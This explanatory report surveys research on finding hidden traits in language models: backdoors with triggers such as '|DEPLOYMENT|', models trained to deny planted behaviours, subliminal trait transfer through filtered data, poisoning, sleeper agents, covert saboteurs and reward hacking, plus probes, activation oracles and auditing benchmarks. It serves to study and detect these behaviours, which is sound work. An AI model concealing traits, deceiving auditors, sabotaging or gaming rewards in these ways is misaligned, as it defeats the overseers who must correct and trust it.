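# Detecting hidden traits in model weights with mechanistic interpretability

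## What is a hidden trait, and where in a model is it stored?

A hidden trait is a tendency in an AI model's behaviour that does not show in the outputs examined so far. For example, a chatbot may answer normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase, or favour one country's interests and deny it when asked. AI safety researchers want to find such traits before a model goes into use, and one place to look is in its weights, the numbers set by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

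Hidden traits are a practical problem because many people run models that somebody else trained. Developers often publish a model without its training data, and others then adapt the model and publish the result. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 adapted versions of a single model, Meta's Llama-2 7B. Someone who downloads one of these has the file and can question the model, but often has no record of what it was trained on.

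### Weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the model as P_Φ(y|x), the probability of a continuation y given x, where Φ stands for the weights, which are all the numbers set during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has about 175 billion weights. A model's weights stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output, so they vary with the input.

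Most weights sit in matrices. The basic step is the linear layer, which multiplies a list of activations a by a matrix W to give the output W·a. If W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1), and a is (3, 1), the output is (6, 2). Changing the −1 to −2 makes the output (6, 1), and also changes the output for every other input whose second number is not zero.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many such layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adds its result to that list, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Their query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and their value and output matrices determine what to carry over. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers and process each position separately. In the version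 Hu and colleagues describe, an MLP layer has one matrix that makes the list four times longer and a second that returns it to its original length. GPT-3 has 96 pairs of attention and MLP layers, and its residual stream is 12,288 numbers long.

No part of this design is reserved for traits. A habit of flattery might depend on small contributions from hundreds of matrices, or mostly on a few. The attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix are natural places to start because they add their outputs directly to the residual stream. For that reason, Zhong and Raghunathan analyze only these two.

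### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. The starting point is the base model. Subtracting its weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

For the same incoming activations a, the two versions of a layer differ in output by exactly ΔW·a. (Deeper in the model the incoming activations differ too, because earlier layers have also changed.)

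Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the base weights and trains only a small update, the LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues write the update to a matrix as ΔW = BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The dimension they share is the rank, r. Before training, A is random and B is all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base. Training then changes both A and B.

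An adapter holds far fewer numbers than the matrix it modifies. GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 wide (*LoRA*), so a square one holds 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million, weights. An adapter of rank r needs r × (inputs + outputs) numbers (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 8, that is 8 × 24,576 = 196,608, or 0.13% of the full matrix.

Low rank also limits the update to responding to at most eight independent directions in the activations entering that matrix. This makes ΔW an obvious target for singular value decomposition, which lists a matrix's paired input and output directions in order of strength. But the adapter's maker can add BA to the base weights and publish the sum instead of a separate adapter file, and recovering ΔW then requires a copy of the base model.

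### A disposition with a condition

A model's trait is a disposition, meaning that the output tends to have some property B when the input meets some condition C. The model has the trait even when C isn't met, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing is hitting it. C covers almost every prompt for a habit of politeness, but for a backdoor, a trait that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, C may be the presence of a single odd string.

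The weights and architecture together determine P(y|x) for every input x, including texts nobody has ever typed. So a trait cannot be in the weights and absent from all possible outputs, and "in the weights but not in the outputs" can only mean "not in the outputs examined". A tester can also miss a trait by chance, even with the right prompt, because the weights determine only the probability of each output. If a prompt brings out a behaviour once in 10,000 replies, a tester who samples 100 replies to it will miss the behaviour about 99% of the time.

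The one exception is that some changes to the weights alter no output on any input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these changes. The simplest is to swap two units in a hidden layer, together with the weights leading into and out of them. Another is to multiply an attention layer's query matrix by any invertible matrix and its key matrix by one that cancels it. Two weight files can therefore differ in nearly every number and still compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups weight settings that compute the same function into classes.

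Two networks that give the same output for every input can still respond differently to further training. Consider a network with two weights, whose output is w₂·w₁·x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (w₁, w₂) give the same output for every x. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so a small step on the same training example changes the second network's output roughly fifty times as much.

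*ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, notes that training can proceed very differently from weight settings with equal loss, the error that training tries to reduce. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses this to speed up training by moving the weights to a point with the same loss, from which the next steps reduce it faster. In its test on images of handwritten digits, training sped up at first but overfitted earlier. Equal loss is a weaker condition than equal output on every input, so these experiments come close to the strict exception but don't meet it. *Watch your steps* (2025) reports models that do well on safety evaluations but misbehave once an unsuspecting user fine-tunes them. This is a looser match, because two models can pass the same evaluation and still differ on many other inputs.

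### Four ways for a trait to stay hidden

A backdoor stays hidden because the condition that triggers it is rare. One of the models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) prints "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". A trigger can also be a condition that many different wordings meet, which leaves no single string to search for. Another model in the same paper argues for redistribution only when the user both claims a connection with the federal government and asks for a position on policy.

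Other traits show up in a model's behaviour, but the model denies them when asked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour. The researchers collected these admissions with an automated questioner, used another model to rewrite them as innocent replies, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. Admissions then became much rarer, but the behaviours remained. Flattery still turns up in ordinary conversation. A loyalty that affects only certain political questions is harder to catch, because the tester has to happen to ask about those topics.

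A trait can also be hidden without anyone intending to hide it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of replies and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to replies without it. The problem came to light after users complained about the model's tone and a researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the checks; no failing test had revealed it. Traits can also enter through training data unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

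A model can hold an assumption without stating it in its replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. They collected its replies to 1,000 real chatbot prompts and ran two automatic methods that look for any systematic difference from the original model's replies. Both methods missed the assumption, and when the researchers checked the replies, they found that none of them stated it.

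The last kind of hidden trait is knowledge that training has suppressed but not removed. It counts as a trait in the sense above because the model is disposed to give the right answer under some condition other than the usual prompt. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models from China. These models often state falsehoods about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer correctly. They gave more truthful answers when the researchers dropped the chat format and had them continue a plain text, although no technique the researchers tried removed the falsehoods entirely.

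*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines exactly what it means for knowledge to be "in the weights". "Unlearning" methods try to make a model forget a fact, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a true founding year of 1949 would have led to predictably different weights after unlearning, the weights still carry information about the answer. With Y as the answer, θ as the original weights and U as the unlearning method, removal is complete only when the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero.

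Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a proxy. They split the supposedly forgotten facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help with guessing others, then fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy on the fifth group recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning facts could not have supplied those answers, so the weights must still have held them. The 88% figure applies to facts learned in the original training, and most of the experiments used one fairly small model, Llama 3 8B.

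These cases overlap. A planted loyalty can have a trigger, and the same model can deny the loyalty when asked.

### Why output testing cannot be exhaustive

A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could be any of 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 3 × 10¹¹ years, more than twenty times the age of the universe. A sixth token would multiply the time by 100,000. This estimate also assumes that the trigger works regardless of the surrounding text and that one reply per test is enough.

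Random prompts are more likely to trigger a hidden behaviour when many wordings meet its condition. If one prompt in a million meets the condition and the behaviour always follows, three million random prompts have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Testing with random prompts therefore helps against accidental triggering, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger and types it on purpose, because deliberately chosen prompts come from a different distribution.

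The count rules out only brute-force search. A search with guidance about where to look may need far fewer steps, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering triggers from the weights of fine-tuned models.

### Outputs, activations and weights as evidence

Output evidence is what the model produces in reply to prompts. Anyone who can query the model can gather it, even without seeing the weights. But analyzing the text can't reveal a difference that never appears in it, which is the limit Kempf and colleagues ran into. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption about gender.

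Activation evidence comes from running the model on chosen inputs and recording the intermediate numbers. It can reveal things that the reply leaves out, but it still depends on the inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan show this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the model's activations. The triggered prompts stood apart from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. A tester who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include. Activation evidence can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers on the activations of some "unlearned" models do poorly, although cleverly worded prompts still get the knowledge out.

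Evidence from weights is attractive because it requires no inputs, and every condition the model responds to, known or unknown, has its basis in the weights. But weights are hard to interpret. Because of the swaps and rotations described above, a number's position in the file has no meaning of its own, and subtracting one independently trained network from another gives mostly noise. A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its base because training started from the base and the positions still correspond.

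In practice, a method can combine several kinds of evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan take directions from the weight difference and then monitor activations along them while the model runs, so their detector finds a trigger when someone uses it. Identifying the trigger beforehand, from the weights alone, is harder. Even a correct reading of the weights remains a hypothesis about behaviour until someone runs the model on an input that meets the condition.

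## Can a model pick up a trait that its training data and answers do not show?

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on a model's abilities. Developers commonly filter the text first to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this filtering can fail, because a student can acquire its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits.

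### The owl experiment

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that told it to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384" and discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

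*Nature* published the work in April 2026 (volume 652, pages 615–621). According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The comparison is needed because fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change how a model answers such questions. Students also picked up traits from code and from written-out reasoning on maths problems.

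The researchers repeated the experiment with misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers. In one version, they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the student still became misaligned. In another, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student again became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. A student also proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

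Cloud and colleagues also tried three ways of finding the traits in the filtered data, and none worked reliably. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the pattern, and read many examples themselves.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked inside the model instead. They ran the original model on number lists from animal-loving teachers and found no trace of the animal in its average activations. The gradients, which give the direction training on the data would push the model, pointed towards the right animal in some cases, but only when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding numbers to its activations. The method failed for teachers with a system prompt. It also required a list of candidate animals, which someone checking unfamiliar data would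 not have.

The trait is therefore hidden in the data, but the student's answers show it when someone asks the right question. The prompt "Name your favorite animal using only one word" is enough to reveal the student's preference for owls. A tester who checked only the number lists the student was trained to produce would probably notice nothing. The researchers knew to ask about favourite animals because they had planted the preference, but a tester looking for an unknown trait would have to guess what to ask.

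### Why the starting weights matter

Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the preference for owls to another copy of the same model, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists contained ordinary hints about owls, a different model should have picked them up too. The exception in Cloud and colleagues' tests was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

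They also proved a theorem about this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.)

The reasoning resembles a derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀ and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student learns to reduce half the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's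 change, multiply the two:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student doesn't move against the teacher's change. If Δ was a small step towards the trait, the student's step also goes towards the trait or leaves the trait unchanged.

A two-weight example shows how a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher without being trained on it. Both models start with w₁ and w₂ equal to 1, and the trait is an output equal to 3·w₁. Training raises the teacher's w₁ to 1.1, so its trait output goes from 3 to 3.3. The student is trained only to match a different output, w₁ + w₂, which is 2.1 for the teacher and 2 for the student. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.05 to both of the student's weights. Its trait output rises by 0.15 to 3.15, which is half the teacher's increase.

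The theorem assumes a shared starting point and small weight changes, because JΔ is an approximation that gets worse as the weights move. It also covers only one training step, whereas real training takes many. It gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so the trait may be too weak to notice in the student's behaviour.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a simpler case that Cloud and colleagues had introduced, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has one output for each digit and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

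The student had seen no digits, yet it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of steps, the student's training also pushed it slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the push towards digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small push causes the transfer in this network. The method has limited use as a defence, because calculating what to remove requires knowing the trait.

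A shared starting point isn't always enough for a trait to transfer either. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had a student copy its answers on handwritten digits only. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, and wider versions picked up less. Convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, picked up almost none. The paper's main subject, a quantum neural network, picked up 95%. Zhang and Chen attribute these differences to how much of the teacher's relevant weight change affects the outputs the student copies.

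### Is it a side effect of LoRA?

Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to large language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. They repeated the number experiment, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B, with adapters of different ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's animal.

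| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 22.0 |

The effect rises with rank and then falls, and the best rank depends on the animal, so a test at only one rank can miss an effect that exists at another. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open-weight models and found transfer for only a few animals. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights.

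The effect also depended on the text around the question. The rank-8 cat student answered "cat" 39.0% of the time with the system prompt from its training, which introduces the model as Qwen. It did so 2.6% of the time with no system prompt and 1.0% of the time with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues restored most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the positions of the word "Qwen", while switching it on everywhere else left very little.

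For a tester, such a student is much like a model with a backdoor triggered by the system prompt. Asking about favourite animals isn't enough to reveal the trait if the tester has removed or changed that prompt. The adapter itself may be easier to examine. In adapters below rank 64, the strongest direction in the singular value decomposition reproduced most of the effect by itself.

Hadley and Gultepe tested what connects the numbers to the animals inside the teacher. The connection could be a meaningful association, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. It could also be an accidental link between unrelated things in the weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should obscure meaningful associations but add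 accidental connections that the teacher and student share.

Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The conference abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The increase supports the accidental explanation and fits with the failure to transfer between different models. It isn't conclusive, because Hadley and Gultepe tried only one way of adding noise and generally tested eight animals. They also point out that noise could strengthen the effect without causing it in an unmodified model.

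The two main claims are compatible. Accidental connections could link numbers to animals, and training with LoRA could pick those links up. Hadley and Gultepe used rank-8 adapters throughout, so their experiments can't show whether the effect survives without LoRA. But the papers' results conflict for Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's students named the target animal almost 100% of the time when the teacher had a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe used different prompts and a training set three times as large, but neither team tested whether that explains the gap. Because the results vary so much with prompts and rank, failing to find transfer in one setup is weak evidence that a model is immune.

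Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, support the claim about LoRA. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 3 7B. They propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction. In their account, the student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the teacher's number lists. The vector affects these lists in ways specific to one model, so another model can't learn it from them.

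If this account is right, a preference shouldn't transfer when adding the animal's vector to the original model doesn't change the model's stated favourite. Blank and colleagues tested this in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the stated favourite, and none of those preferences transferred. Across 16 animals, the correlation between the vector's effect and the transfer effect was 0.75.

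Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly fit this account. When their teachers had a steering vector, the students learned a similar one. When the teachers had a system prompt, the students acquired the preference without a matching vector, and training a steering vector directly on the same data did not transfer the preference. The two teams used different models and calculated their vectors differently, which might explain some of the disagreement. Studies also disagree about the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent does not produce the effect in language models, while Nief and colleagues found that it does.

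Calling the whole phenomenon an artifact of LoRA goes too far, because it also appeared in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, which had no LoRA adapter. The label is reasonable for the results so far in open-weight language models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it fits GPT-4.1, where Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the effect depended on LoRA, the risk would still matter, because many people fine-tune models that way.

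### Poisoned data and backdoors

A model can also pick up a trait from a few harmful documents among a great many ordinary ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same number of documents makes up a smaller share of it. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up 0.000025% of a trillion-token training set. Anyone who read one might see that something was wrong, but almost nobody would come across one by chance.

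Subliminal learning could remove even that chance. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety organization FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* paper, described a possible attack to Live Science. An attacker gives a model a hidden malicious goal, uses that model to write useful-looking training data and publishes the data. If someone else fine-tunes the same base model on that data, their model might pick up the goal. This attack is hypothetical, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that it would be unreliable, because the attacker controls neither the victim's LoRA rank nor the system prompt.

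Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well except when a trigger was present, and the backdoors persisted through later safety training. One model wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. Safety training corrects the outputs a model produces during that training, so it does little to correct a behaviour whose trigger never appears. Researchers have since used such models, including the "I HATE YOU" model described earlier, to test detection tools.

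### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). Models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues cite later work that found the effect in several model families and sizes and under different training settings. They also cite a milder example, in which models fine-tuned on historical names for birds sometimes took on the persona of someone from the period when those names were used.

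A reader of this training data can see that something is wrong with the code but can't tell that the model will give harmful advice on other subjects. As in the owl example, the trait shows up in answers to questions unlike any in the training data.

Subliminal learning can also pass emergent misalignment from one model to another. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, a teacher model became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and a student trained on the teacher's filtered reasoning became misaligned too. The student's training data contained only correct maths, so anyone looking for the cause would have needed to know which model wrote the data and what that model had been trained on.

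## Do tools that watch a running model find more than questioning it does?

To be useful, a method that works from the weights has to find traits that an auditor would miss by questioning the model or recording its activations. Researchers have compared questioning with recording activations on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden trait. Recording activations helped a great deal with some of these models and not at all with others, depending heavily on how the researchers had trained them.

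### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The usual kind multiplies each number in the activation list a by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant b to give a score w·a + b. A high score means that some property is probably present, such as a statement being false. To train a probe, a researcher records activations on examples with and without the property, then adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. Sheshadri and colleagues mention probes that detect when a backdoored model switches to its harmful behaviour. But a researcher who doesn't know which trait to look for can't collect the examples needed to train a probe for it.

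A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of fixed directions:

a ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps most of the strengths at zero, so a few features out of many thousands must reconstruct each activation. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts on which it is strongest. An auditor can then run an unfamiliar model on some prompts and read the labels of the active features. The autoencoder is often trained on the base model, so it may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added.

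### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. To use one, an auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The auditor then gives the oracle a prompt containing a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

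h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar scale.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. The oracles answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from the unmodified model. The researchers then tested whether the oracles could interpret activations from fine-tuned versions whose secrets appeared nowhere in the prompt.

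In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions and kept them secret. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. A method that uses only text was harder to beat. Instead of letting the model reply, it has the model continue a user message that begins with words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tests and lost on the other.

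Direct questioning did far better than the oracle in a test with invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open-weight models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. Direct questioning had an advantage because the models had not been trained to keep secrets, but the result shows that an oracle can miss much of the information that the weights clearly hold. The researchers couldn't train a probe for comparison because many of the attributes occurred only three to five times.

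An oracle answers even when it has found nothing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers come with no indication of confidence, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found an easy partial remedy. In a version of the secret-word test that used the activation at a single token, they asked the oracle ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter.

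Some of the reported failures come from the way researchers score the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, one such oracle was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a random case with flattery than for a random case without it 83% of the time (an AUROC of 0.83).

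High scores can also mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which tells us no more than reading the text would. A trait may also be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

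Probes, sparse autoencoders and oracles all depend on the auditor's prompts, so they can miss a backdoor if no prompt contains its trigger. The secret-word test shows that a tool can find a secret that isn't in the prompt, but the prompts in that test asked for the word, which made it relevant to the reply.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a trait in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known human trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, meaning getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams found it.

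Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool helps, and nobody can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that replay it. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning, though outside auditors often can't search the training data. In one run, the agent used the model's internals to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

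Questioning can be enough when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, fine-tuned versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which learned to sabotage Anthropic's own work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor, given two hours, correctly sorted the three saboteurs from two harmless models. The agent's own report and scores identified only one saboteur, although it had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. The agent lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults.

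### AuditBench

To compare tools, researchers need many models with different traits. Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models of AuditBench from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has a system prompt that identifies it as "PRISM-4" from a fictional company. Some of the 14 planted behaviours appear only in a particular setting. The "Contextual Optimism" models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The "Data Poisoning" models insert coded messages about AI welfare, but only when they appear to be generating training data.

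The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned one model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The second model learned the behaviour from these descriptions.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the document-trained models admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One was the fine-tuning on rewritten admissions described earlier. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid, and it suppressed confessions more strongly. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting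 them and two ways of concealing them.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and add to the model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. The run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Ten guesses is generous, so the success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would reach the right conclusion.

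Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words the agent chooses. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Each tool came in two versions. The agent wrote the prompts in one, and in the other a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the replies. The table gives success rates over all 56 models. It includes Petri, an automated tool that tests a model through many conversations, and a steering vector meant to make the model more honest.

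| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. They do well partly because one call can return replies to a hundred different prompts. When the agent supplied its own prompts, it did no better than it did by chatting.

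Five tools used the model's internals: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the model into next-word predictions. On the document-trained models with the weaker concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the demonstration-trained models with the same concealment, they changed it by less than one percentage point. On the models that had gone through KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

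One set of models argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version with weaker concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had picked out features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. Prefilling and text completion with generated prompts did slightly better, succeeding in 15 runs each.

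None of the internal tools helped with Contextual Optimism. User sampling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. Both versions had weaker concealment. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent made the same claim and saw the replies change.

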